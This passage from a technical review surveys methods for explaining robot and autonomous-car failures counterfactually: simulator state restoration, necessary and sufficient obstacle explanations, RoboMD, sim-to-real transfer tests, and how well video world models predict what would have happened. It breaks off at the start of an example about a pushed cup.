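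Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* guide describes two ways to save a simulation. A snapshot holds the changing quantities, such as positions and velocities. A checkpoint also holds the contacts between objects and the solver's stored values, so a restored run matches the original bit for bit. Both work only in a scene with the same objects and physics settings. Loading a checkpoint into a scene that doesn't match fails, while loading a snapshot may silently corrupt the state. Moving a box is therefore straightforward, but adding one changes the scene's structure. One workaround is to build the scene with spare boxes and park them out of the robot's reach.

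Restoring all positions and velocities may not fully reset a simulator. In *Reset simulator state*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user restored them manually for a simulated hand holding an object. Sometimes the hand kept its grip, and sometimes the object dropped immediately, possibly because contact information was missing.

Repeating the random draws has limits too. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* page guarantees identical results for rigid bodies and jointed robots if the user keeps the same seed, hardware and software version. The guarantee does not cover cloth or soft bodies, so one could not count on replaying a run in which a robot folds a towel. ManiSkill, a simulator for manipulation tasks, may randomise the shapes, positions and textures of objects at each reset. According to its *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* page, users can reproduce a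 run by seeding the random numbers for each parallel copy of the environment or by saving the environment's state.

Users mostly have to reject impossible scenes themselves. MuJoCo resets the simulation when a value becomes invalid or too large, which catches a calculation that has diverged but not an implausible arrangement of furniture. The rules for rejecting a scene depend on the task. The EARL comparison, for example, uses three conditions on bikes and stations.

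### Which obstacles caused the crash?

With these operations, one can remove objects from a scene and rerun it to find out which of them mattered. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated cars, each driven by a neural network, that crash on a track full of obstacles. The method treats the network as a black box, so it would work the same way whether or not the network was trained with reinforcement learning.

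Let N be the set of all obstacles in the crash scene, and let c(S) be the result of a run with only the obstacles in S on the track. The result is either that the car reached the end or which obstacle it hit. There are two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a set S with c(S) = c(N), such that no smaller part of S gives the same result. These obstacles reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.
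- A necessary explanation is a set R with c(N without R) ≠ c(N), such that removing a smaller part of R would not change the result. Taking these obstacles away averts the crash.

In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, because the car still hits obstacle 6 when only those three are present. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they are a necessary explanation, although they could not cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but Yaacov and colleagues consider that answer uninteresting, and in their experiments they excluded the obstacle that the car hit from the search.

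Removing obstacle 5 may not be enough, even though it belongs to both sufficient sets. There may be other sufficient sets without it, and the car steers differently whenever an obstacle disappears, so each removal needs its own run.

The two kinds of explanation have different uses. A developer who wants more examples of a rare crash can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, vary the rest, and run the car again. Someone who wants to prevent the crash needs the necessary explanation, obstacles 1 and 3, which is the only one of the two that is a counterfactual.

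The definitions build on *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), who dealt only with sufficient explanations. They pointed out that obstacles the car never saw can't have caused its crash, and that the comparison must distinguish between types of crash. In one of their scenes, the car still crashed after they removed the second obstacle, but it hit a different one, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

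This second precaution is less suitable for repairs. Under the definition of a necessary explanation, the result has changed even if the car misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4, which is hardly an improvement.

### Ranking obstacles by responsibility

A scene with 18 removable obstacles has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets to remove, so Yaacov and colleagues rank the obstacles first. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is

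1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it)

or zero if no necessary explanation contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 in the example each have a responsibility of 1/2. Calculating this exactly would take too many runs, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample:

1. Rerun the crash and list the obstacles that the car saw and that the search may move.
2. Alter randomly chosen sets of these obstacles and run each altered scene.
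3. Keep the sets that changed the result, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also did.
4. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
5. Remove the highest-scoring obstacle from the original scene, then the top two, and so on until the result changes.
6. Check whether some part of the removed group would have been enough.

A poor ranking slows the search but does not make its answer invalid, because step 5 will eventually remove every obstacle if necessary. With 50 runs in step 2, the method needed fewer runs in total than trying sets in order of size on all 15 tracks and for every number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The total fell from 301 to 76 runs on one track in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved road in MetaDrive, a more detailed simulator.

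A guided search can take more runs than trying every set if its sample is too small. When Elimelech and colleagues looked for sufficient explanations among 15 obstacles, trying every set took a median of 1,152 runs. Their guided search took 1,261 with a sample of 100 runs and 399 with a sample of 200.

The score is the same, however, whether averting the crash requires removing an obstacle or only nudging it. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore moved obstacles as well as removing them and changed the score to 1 / (1 + d), where d is the smallest distance that averts the crash. In one scene, removing any one of five obstacles was enough to avert the crash, so all five had an original responsibility score of 1. Their new scores ranged from 0.36 (a distance of about 1.8) to 0.90 (about 0.11), and the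 three obstacles that were sufficient for the crash scored highest.

### A comparison with DeCaF and random search

Knowing which obstacles matter narrows the search for the smallest change that avoids a crash. Yaacov and Elimelech's team used a third of a fixed number of runs to find necessary explanations. They used the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations, by random amounts, and returned the closest scene that avoided the original crash. They compared this with moving obstacles at random and with an existing method called DeCaF.

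Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, designed DeCaF for models built in Simulink, a standard engineering tool. DeCaF alters input signals over time instead of obstacles. In their main example, a simulated gearbox lets the engine exceed its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF describes the throttle by seven values and the brake by three, and it found that changing two throttle values and one brake value would have kept the engine within the limit.

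DeCaF first runs many tests and labels each as a pass or a fail. It trains a surrogate model on these results, uses the model to search for a passing input close to the failed one, and then replays the candidate in the simulator. The best version combined a tree of linear formulas, similar to the one used for the docking vessel, with a search for the nearest passing examples. It repaired an average of 82% of failures across the gearbox, a cruise control and a line of cars following each other, none of which is a reinforcement learning agent. DeCaF also derives a general rule from its repairs, such as keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds.

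In LiteRacer, random search and the method based on necessary explanations both found a valid change for every crash, while DeCaF usually found one for 80–100% of them. MetaDrive was harder. The table shows the share of crashes for which each method found a valid change, out of 100 crashes per track.

| MetaDrive track and budget | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
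| Curve, 100 runs | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Curve, 200 runs | 89% | 68% | 80% |
| Curve, 300 runs | 92% | 70% | 85% |
| Straight, 100 runs | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Straight, 200 runs | 80% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed, 100 runs | 80% | 54% | 60% |

Random search beats DeCaF in every row, which is surprising because it did worse than the nearest-neighbour search in Ghazal and colleagues' own tests. The results probably differ because their random search used the surrogate model to judge candidates, while the one in the table ran every candidate in the simulator. The validity figures also need some caution, because the paper describes the task as finding a scene in which the car passes but defines validity as avoiding the original failure. A crash into another obstacle might therefore count as valid.

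Random search is simple, but it makes larger changes to the scene. With 19 obstacles and 400 runs, the average distance from the original scene over all 15 tracks was 0.28 for necessary explanations, 0.44 for DeCaF and 0.79 for random search, counting only crashes that all three methods solved. With fewer runs, DeCaF came about as close to the original scene as necessary explanations did. The methods differed less in run time. On the curve with 19 obstacles, 400 runs took 15 minutes for necessary explanations, 21 for DeCaF and 13 for random search. A physical robot that took three minutes per run would need 20 hours for the same number of runs.

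### When the scene is not the only source of variation

All three papers on the driving crashes assume that only the scene varies between runs. Under that assumption, the same obstacles always produce the same crash, so one run is enough to test the effect of removing an obstacle.

Suppose instead that the car hits obstacle 6 in 70% of runs with the full set of obstacles, and in 30% of runs without 1 and 3. If each scene were run once, the car would crash in the first and not in the second only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. "Sufficient" and "necessary" would then have to be defined with a probability threshold, as in counterfactuals for noisy sensors, and each candidate would need many runs.

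A controllable simulator can enforce the assumption by fixing the random draws. The explanation then holds only for those draws, so anyone who wants a repair that works in future runs should repeat the test with many different draws.

### RoboMD, an agent that looks for failures

The driving studies begin with a crash that has already happened, but developers may also want to know which conditions will make a robot fail before it goes into use. There are far too many combinations of lighting, colour and shape to test. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a second agent to look for conditions that cause failures. The policies it tests control robot arms. Most of them learned by imitating demonstrations, and a few by reinforcement learning from recorded data.

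In the simpler version, the developers supply a list of possible changes. For the task of lifting a cube there were 21:

- four cube colours and three cube sizes
- four table colours and two table sizes
- four robot colours
- four lighting conditions

RoboMD's agent makes one change after another, for example turning the table black and then halving the light. It receives a positive reward if the arm fails and a negative one if the arm succeeds.

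The other version is meant to cover changes that nobody listed. Sagar and colleagues first recorded runs under various conditions and labelled each as a success or a failure. They then trained a network to turn the camera image and a short text description into 512 numbers, called an embedding. Part of the training minimises

Σ dᵢⱼ over pairs with the same result + Σ max(0, m − dᵢⱼ) over pairs with different results

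where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of runs i and j. This pulls successes towards other successes and failures towards other failures, and pushes the two groups at least a distance m apart.

The agent acts by picking any point in this 512-dimensional space. The program finds the nearest recorded run and assumes that the new point would have the same result, without moving a real or simulated robot. The reward for finding a failure shrinks as the point gets farther from the recorded runs, because the guess is less reliable there. It also shrinks when the agent picks the same point repeatedly.

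This search takes very little compute, but it gives up some of the control that a simulator offers. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points in the space don't correspond to any physically possible scene. A failure the agent finds in this space is a prediction, which somebody has to test by building the scene and running the arm.

The team tested RoboMD's predictions on 500 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD correctly identified the condition more likely to cause failure in 76–84% of pairs, depending on the task. The best vision-language model they tried, GPT-4o with five examples, averaged 54%, hardly better than guessing, though much stronger models have appeared since. On 21 variations absent from training, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

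The test on a physical robot was much smaller. RoboMD ranked four objects by how likely a UR5e industrial arm was to fail with them: bread, a red cube, a milk carton and a can of Sprite. The order matched the real results, although bread had not been in the training data. A random order of four objects would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

In the simulated lifting task, one policy's accuracy rose from 68% to 93% after further training on failures that RoboMD selected. Training on all known failures used seven times as much data and reached only 85%.

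### From a failure to its repair

RoboMD searches for any condition under which a policy fails. Its reward has no term for distance from the ordinary scene, so a slight change counts as much as a drastic one. A counterfactual repair instead starts from one failure and must find the nearest scene in which the task succeeds.

RoboMD's embedding would be a poor measure of "nearest" because distance in it does not correspond to how much someone would have to change in the room. Training places scenes close together when they have the same result, so a red table and dim light may end up as neighbours only because the arm fails with both.

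A failure found by RoboMD can still be the starting point for a repair. Suppose its agent has turned the table black, halved the light and enlarged the table, and the arm now drops the cube. Some of these changes may not have contributed to the failure. If the simulator gives the same result every time, testing every way of undoing them, singly or in combination, takes at most seven runs. If restoring the light alone is enough, the explanation is "The arm would have lifted the cube in normal light." Finding how much light the arm needed takes a further search, with the table still black and enlarged. Elimelech and colleagues divide the work similarly, using one program to search for crashes and another to explain each one.

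## Does an explanation found in simulation hold on the real robot?

A search in a simulator can find the smallest change that would have saved a run, but its answer describes only the simulator until somebody tests it on the robot. Three things can fail to carry over:

- The policy may behave differently. The corridor robot brakes in time in simulation but brakes late in the real corridor, because its real sensor returns different readings.
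- The model may predict the outcome wrongly. The robot brakes at the same point, but the real floor is more slippery and it collides more often than predicted.
- The explanation may be false. A dry floor would have prevented the collision in the simulator, but it would not have done so in the corridor.

How accurately a simulator predicts failures doesn't determine whether an explanation found in it is true of the real robot. Suppose the simulated robot collides in 90% of runs on a wet floor and 10% on a dry one, which suggests that the wet floor causes most of the collisions. If the physical robot collides in 60% and 5% of runs on the same floors, the predictions were inaccurate, but the explanation holds because a dry floor still prevents most collisions. If it collides in 90% and 85%, perhaps because its brakes are worn, the explanation is wrong even though the simulator predicted the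 wet-floor rate correctly.

### Learning from 20,000 simulated drops

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, used simulation to explain why a robot failed to stack one 5 cm cube on another. There was no learned policy. The robot moved its gripper to a chosen position above the lower cube and let go, so the explanations concern only a change of outcome. The method has six steps:

1. Simulate 20,000 drops with random sideways offsets of up to 3 cm, random heights between 0.4 and 10 cm, and random colours, and record whether the upper cube stays on.
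2. Divide each range into intervals, five for each of the two horizontal offsets and seven for the height.
3. Use statistical tests to find out which variables affect success. The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here the arrows to success came from the height and both offsets, but not from the colours.
4. Calculate the success rate for each of the 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 combinations of intervals, which leaves about 114 simulated drops for each.
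5. After a failure, run a breadth-first search. It tries every combination that is one interval change away, then every combination two changes away, and so on, until it finds one with a predicted success rate above 80%.
6. Turn the difference into a sentence, such as "stacked too high and too far to the right".

In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 8 cm with an offset of 2 cm to the front, which had a predicted success rate of zero. The search returned a height of 3.2–4.5 cm and an offset of 0.6–1.8 cm, with a predicted rate of 85%. In another, the cube was 1.5 cm off to one side and fell from 5 cm. Either lowering it by one interval or moving it one interval closer to the centre would have been enough, so the robot's explanation depended on the order in which the search tried the variables.

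### What the 70% measures

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then tested the network's predictions on two physical robots without retraining it. One was TIAGo, a service robot with a two-fingered gripper, and the other was a UR3 arm with a suction gripper. Each robot made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 settings. The settings combined offsets of 0, 1 and 2 cm in each direction with heights of 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 5 cm.

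The paper reports a "sim2real accuracy" of 71% for TIAGo and 69% for the UR3. It describes this as the normalised difference between the predicted and measured success rates, but gives no formula. The figure is probably 100% minus the average difference, which would mean the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Some of that error comes from the small number of trials. If the true success rate at a setting is 50%, the rate measured over five attempts will be off by about 19 points on average.

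On this reading, a score of 70% is easy to reach, since a model that predicted 50% everywhere would score 75% if the real success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The pattern of errors is more informative than the score, as the predictions were worst for the higher drops, where real success declined earlier than predicted, at heights of around 2 or 3.5 cm.

This matters for the repairs, which the team did not run. The suggested height is 3.2–4.5 cm in the first example, and also in the second if the robot lowers the cube. At those heights, the real robots were already doing worse than the network predicted. "Too high" is probably still correct, but the suggested height may not be low enough. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for the conditions under which simulated robot arms fail, cites earlier evidence that the parameters that cause failure tend to transfer even when the exact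 thresholds differ. A counterfactual depends on the threshold, so it may be wrong even when it names the right cause.

A second task, dropping a tennis ball into a plate, bowl or glass, gave similar results. The network learned from 800,000 simulated drops and scored 72% on the physical TIAGo. It was worst on the plate, predicting far more successes than the robot achieved, possibly because the real plate was not perfectly flat. One of the example explanations was that a drop failed because the plate was too small, but on the real robot it might well have failed with a larger plate too.

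*CaRE* (2023) comes closer to measuring whether the explanation itself transfers, because it scores the causes a model identifies. It used a causal model from a simulated Husky to diagnose failed missions and excessive energy use on a TurtleBot3. Accuracy was 8% lower than on the Husky, precision 4% lower and recall 6% lower. Adding data from the TurtleBot3 reduced the model's prediction error.

### When the failure was partly bad luck

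In the example with the 1.5 cm offset, the network predicted a 58% chance of success for the drop that failed, so the cube would probably have stayed on if the robot had repeated the same drop. A lower drop raises the predicted chance to 91%, but that doesn't show that it would have kept the cube on in that particular attempt.

Cannizzaro, Routley and Kunze (2023), in *Towards a Causal Probabilistic Framework for Prediction, Action-Selection & Explanations*, object that explanations like Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's can diverge from true counterfactuals when chance strongly affects the outcome. They propose a model for answering questions about the recorded run. These explanations are still useful to someone who wants fewer failures in future and so cares about the success rate, but the objection limits what a robot can truthfully claim about a single accident.

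A later system, described by Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) in *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, explicitly represents the uncertainty from a robot's errors in seeing and placing blocks. It simulates each new tower instead of looking up its success rate in a fixed table. The system predicted with 88.6% accuracy whether simulated towers would stand, and a simulated robot that used it to choose where to place blocks succeeded in 94.2% of tasks. The team also demonstrated it on a physical domestic robot, but left counterfactual explanations for future work.

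### From explaining failures to preventing them

The follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), applies the same search before the robot acts. If the predicted success rate is too low, the robot moves to the middle of the nearest intervals that should work. In 40,000 test drops, this cut the failure rate from 74% to 1.9%.

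These drops used the same kind of simulation that produced the training data, with no robot, only cubes that started in the chosen position and fell. The 97% therefore shows that the network had learned the simulator well. The network also wrongly predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded without correction.

The paper also covers a task in which the robot stacks three cubes on a fourth. In simulation, corrections reduced failures from 81% to 20% with a network that covers all three drops, and to 18% with a simpler one that treats each drop separately. The larger network is still useful for explanations because it can identify an early mistake that only matters later.

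The team tested two of these explanations on a real robot. In one case, the robot placed each cube 1 cm off in both directions from the one below. Each placement looked safe on its own, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The network's correction was to place the first cube less far to the right, and the tower then stood in all three trials. In the other case, the first cube was 2 cm too far to the right. The original tower again fell every time, while the corrected one always stayed up.

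If a correction made no difference, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three falls all happened without it and the three successes all happened with it, and a one in 400 chance of this in both cases. So these two repairs very probably worked. But the trials don't show that the correction had to involve the first cube. Moving the second cube the same distance towards the centre might have kept the tower standing just as well.

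### Which errors in the simulator mattered?

A simulator differs from the world in many ways, most of which don't affect the result. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the differences that do. Given a run in which a policy did worse than in the simulator, the method looks for the time steps responsible for the drop. The explanation is that the policy would have earned a higher return if those steps had gone as the simulator predicted.

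The researchers' main example is a reinforcement learning agent that plays Pong. In the ordinary game, which serves as the simulator, it earns the maximum return of 21. The "real world" is the same game, except that the agent's screen goes black on 15 frames, and its return falls to 15. The "real world" is therefore a second simulator that differs from the first only in a change the researchers made.

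The method starts from a recording of the run with the blackouts. For any set S of time steps, it builds a hybrid run in which the simulator determines the steps in S and the recording determines the rest. If the hybrid run departs from the recording, the simulator takes over until the run reaches a state that exactly matches a recorded one. G(S) is the return of this hybrid run. It is 15 when S is empty and 21 when S contains every step.

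Replacing one step at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Apart from its sign, the credit for step t is

φₜ = average over all orders of [G(S ∪ {t}) − G(S)]

where S contains the steps that come before t in a given order of replacement. The credits add up to the whole gap, which is 6 points here.

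The method is better at identifying the responsible steps than at ranking them, because the credit for one step can include points lost to a later error. Suppose an error at step 10 loses two points and another at step 50 loses four. If we replace only step 10, the run leaves the recording for good and the simulator supplies everything afterwards. The second error never occurs, so the gain is 6. Replacing only step 50 gains 4, and replacing both gains 6. Averaged over the two possible orders, step 10 gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and step 50 gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2, although the later error lost more points.

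The Pong run has about 1,860 steps, which gives far too many sets to try. Li and colleagues reduce the work by repeated halving:

1. Split the run into two halves and calculate a credit for each half as if it were a single step.
2. Discard any block with a negligible credit.
3. Split the remaining blocks in half and repeat until each block is a single step.

With two responsible steps, each round tests at most four blocks, so there are at most 16 sets to try. The search took 156 simulated runs and found that only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1311 were responsible. The one at step 536 led to a lost point at step 600. The agent recovered from the other 13 blackouts within a few moves. When the team removed only the two responsible blackouts, the return went back to 21. Without the halving, 5,000 runs were not enough to find both steps.

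The shortcut works best when few steps matter and their effects are in the same direction. If one error helps the agent and another in the same block hurts it, their credits can cancel, and the search may discard both. If many steps matter, the number of sets grows exponentially and the advantage disappears.

The largest prediction errors are not necessarily the most important. A learned model predicted that a simulated humanoid robot would stand up from the floor, but in a physics simulator it fell over backwards. In the four intervals with the largest errors, the model misplaced parts of the body by up to 250 mm, but correcting these intervals closed only 3% of the gap between the predicted and simulated returns. Correcting the ten intervals with the highest credits closed the whole gap. Two of these ten had errors of only 16 and 14 mm, but they came before the fall.

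The method would suit a physical robot in that it needs only one recorded run and no further trials. However, the simulator needs recorded states it can start from, and a robot's log does not contain these. The team checked its answer in Pong by repeating the run, which nobody could do on a physical robot.

### What a simulator gets right about failure

An experiment with a small wheeled robot, the LeoRover, suggests that some claims transfer much better than others. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) looked for patches of noise in the camera image that would make the rover leave a taped track. Its controller was a neural network trained on a driving dataset, not by reinforcement learning. They selected 60 patterns of patches, half of which had caused failures in simulation. They ran each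 pattern once on the physical rover and compared the result with two simulated runs.

| Simulated result | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (61 runs) | 58 | 3 |
| No failure (59 runs) | 28 | 31 |

When the simulator predicted a failure, the real rover failed 95% of the time, compared with 72% across all the patterns. When it predicted that the rover would be safe, the real rover still failed almost half the time. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may account for some of the wrong predictions.

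It is risky to base a repair on an explanation such as "the robot would have succeeded if the cube had been lower", because it predicts a success, and predictions of success were the unreliable ones here.

The study also shows why a test needs a comparison with random changes. In simulation, typically 70% of the patterns from the team's guided search caused failures, compared with 54% of those from a search that placed its patches at random. Much of the effect came from adding noise, regardless of where it was placed.

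### A test for one explanation

To find out whether an explanation transfers, somebody has to rebuild the counterfactual scene, run it, and compare it with both the original scene and random changes of the same size. A suitable protocol would be:

1. Before any real trials, write down the explanation, the predicted success rates and what counts as success.
2. Run the original scene on the robot to check that it fails there too.
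3. Build the counterfactual scene, measure it with something other than the robot's own sensors, and run it.
4. For each comparison trial, make a new random change of the same size, using the same measure of distance as the search. Redraw any scene that is physically impossible, but don't use the simulator to select scenes that it expects to fail.
5. Mix the three kinds of trial in random order.

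For the cube that fell from 8 cm with a 2 cm offset, the midpoints of the suggested intervals are about 4.1 cm lower and 0.8 cm closer to the centre. A random change of the same size would move the cube 4.1 cm up or down and 0.8 cm in any horizontal direction, so about half of these changes would also lower it. If the trials with a lowered cube succeed whichever way it moves sideways, height alone was probably the cause, and the explanation should not have included the offset.

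The table gives some possible success rates and what they would mean.

| Original scene | Counterfactual scene | Random changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% | The explanation holds on the robot. |
| 20% | 80% | 75% | Almost any change of this size helps, so the stated cause is not special. |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | The failure transferred but the explanation did not. |
| 75% | 80% | 75% | The robot rarely fails in this scene, so there is little to explain. |

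The test would take about six hours at three minutes per trial, with 39 trials of each kind, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 50%. Confirming that the change is the smallest that works would require more trials with smaller changes. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's tower trials compared original and corrected scenes but did not include random changes. The PR2 test, in which a person added a cube by hand, did not include them either.

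If the robot runs a learned policy, the tester should also record its commands to help explain why a counterfactual scene that succeeded in simulation fails on the robot. If the first commands already differ from the simulated ones, the cause is probably the policy's sensor input. If the commands match but the object slips, the cause is more likely the simulator's physics.

A true explanation may have less effect on a physical robot than in simulation, because more can go wrong on the robot. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) trains robots to recover from failures, using recoveries that it has checked by running the alternatives. On a physical robot, its policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two other methods, a smaller advantage than in simulation. The team attributes the smaller gap to missed objects, failed grasps and other errors that a better recovery policy could not overcome,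 and acknowledges that 30 trials are too few to show that its method is better.

Some counterfactual scenes are also too dangerous to build. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) studied a car that reverses and then spins to face forwards, a manoeuvre that can end in a rollover. The team used simulation to choose conditions in which the car should complete the turn safely, tested the real car in them at about 6 m/s, and compared the measurements with simulated runs under matching conditions. The comparison showed that the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were physically inconsistent with each other, which neither dataset had shown alone. Researchers could partly test an explanation of a crash in a similar way at low speed, but the result might not hold at the crash's original speed.

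## Can a learned world model say what would have happened?

If a counterfactual scene is too slow or dangerous to build, and nobody has written a simulator for it, a world model may be able to replace the robot. A world model learns from recordings to predict what follows from an action. Many recent world models for robots generate video. They take the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and predict the images that the cameras would record. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the process repeats without a robot.

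A learned world model could forecast how often the robot would succeed if a cup were 4 cm farther away. It is harder to answer a question about one recorded run, such as whether a robot that dropped a greasy cup would have kept hold of it by lifting more slowly, with the same grease on the handle. Better models and data can improve forecasts, but they cannot fully settle questions of this kind.

### Forecasting success in edited scenes

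*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares forecasts with more than 1,600 trials on ALOHA 2, a physical two-armed robot. The team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on recordings of robots and used it to test eight versions of a vision-language-action model. The versions had learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

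The first test covered five familiar tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model generated an eight-second episode for each trial, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The resulting success rates ranked the eight policies accurately and rose and fell with the real rates, but they were too low.

The team then tested altered scenes in four steps:

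1. Take the image from the overhead camera and have an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, make a change described in words.
2. Have another version of Veo 2 generate the matching views from the other three cameras.
3. Run the policy in the video model, starting from these four images.
4. Rebuild the edited scene on a real table as closely as possible, and run the policy there too.

RoboART, the earlier system that predicted failures from edited photographs, edited each camera's image separately and judged only the start of an episode. The Veo system generates the other camera views from one edited image and simulates the whole episode, so it predicts changes in outcome more directly.

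The four changes were a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best policy, the video model predicted that the toys would matter least, the background more and the unfamiliar object most, and the real trials gave the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though this is based on only a handful of conditions. The team also measured how serious the model's ranking mistakes were. For each condition, they took the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the model had wrongly ranked above or below it. These differences averaged 6 percentage points, so the mistakes involved conditions of similar difficulty.

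The generated videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. A search for unsafe behaviour produced videos in which the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt both of these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same.

These results support explanations such as "an unfamiliar object hurts this policy more than a soft toy nearby". They give less support to claims that a particular repair would have worked, because the predicted success rates were too low and the team did not search for the smallest change. The world model also simulated contact with small objects poorly. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

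### Finding the point where success turns into failure

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models reproduce the policy failures that small changes cause, using two conventional robot-arm simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, as ground truth. In one scene, moving a cup from 20 to 24 cm away from its original position cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. If the robot fails at 24 cm, "it would have succeeded with the cup 4 cm closer to its original position" is a good counterfactual explanation, and a useful world model should let us find it.

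The team moved, turned or resized one object at a time and ran the policy ten times at each setting. In each simulator they kept 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Some of these differences could have been due to chance, so they measured each pair again with ten new runs per setting. They then ran the same policy in each world model, ten times at each setting. The table shows the results for seven world models in RoboTwin, with a second set of simulator runs for comparison.

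| Change to the object | Correct direction, world models | Correct direction, simulator rerun | Error in the size of the effect, world models | Error, simulator rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 49–69% | 100% | 46–59 points | 0.5 points |
| Orientation | 26–59% | 95% | 49–72 points | 1 point |
| Size | 29–76% | 100% | 50–65 points | 2 points |

In 95% of the 420 comparisons, the world model predicted too small an effect. For example, turning a bottle by a further 20° reduced one policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. In LIBERO, each of the six models tested predicted the direction of the effect correctly in at most 18% of cases. A prediction of no change counted as wrong, and some models predicted success rates too low to show any change. For example, when turning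 a book by 10° lowered real success from 100% to 70%, three of the six predicted 0% at both angles.

A world model can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong causes. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. The DreamDojo world model predicted 6% and 46%. Someone relying on it would try to fix the placing. Zhang and colleagues also compared types and stages of failure on a physical G1 humanoid robot, using 400 real runs, but they tested the success-to-failure points only in simulators.

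*WorldFailBench* did not test Veo, which may be a better model than the seven it covered. The two studies also set different tasks. The Veo team averaged over many scenes and compared broad kinds of change, while *WorldFailBench* tests single steps of a few centimetres or degrees. A model that misplaces every threshold by 5 cm could still correctly rank the effects of soft toys and backgrounds, but it would be useless for finding the smallest change that alters the outcome.

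The training data may be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on expert data, which contain few failed grasps. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a remedy that uses counterfactual failures. The team replayed a successful run in LIBERO up to a chosen moment, then altered the actions so that the robot failed. The original model scored 79.1 on an error measure for 484 held-out failures. Training with 140 counterfactual failures lowered this to 46.9, while training with 140 ordinary policy failures lowered it only to 66.9.

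*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar benefit in RoboTwin. Its baseline model tended to show the robot completing a task after a failed grasp, and further training on counterfactual examples cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Both tests were in simulation, and neither shows that the retrained models can locate a threshold.

### Going back to one recorded run

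Like a hand-built simulator, a world model can return to an earlier moment. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to improve policies for a physical robot. The system stores the world model's memory at each decision, restores it later, and tries other movements from there. A tree search, similar to RACCER's, concentrates on promising branches. The system also compares branches that start from the same decision to learn which movements changed the outcome.

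The robot had to extract a block, toss a ball and play a tabletop version of curling. Its success rates were 10.7 to 11.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. The world model was a version of GE-Sim 2.0, which also did poorly in *WorldFailBench*, but Luo and colleagues kept correcting it with new recordings from the robot. The real trials show that the method trains better policies, but not that any single imagined alternative is what would have happened in the run it started from.

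Restoring the memory recovers what the model has recorded about the situation, but the model then samples a new future for each branch, so the ball may be slippery in one branch and dry in the next. This sampling doesn't enforce what *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the same-world constraint, which is that two plausible videos are a valid counterfactual comparison only if they share the same hidden background conditions.

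The standard way to meet this requirement has three steps. Suppose a robot tries to push a cup 20 cm but the cup slides 26 cm, and someone asks where the cup would have stopped if the robot had tried to push it only 10 cm.

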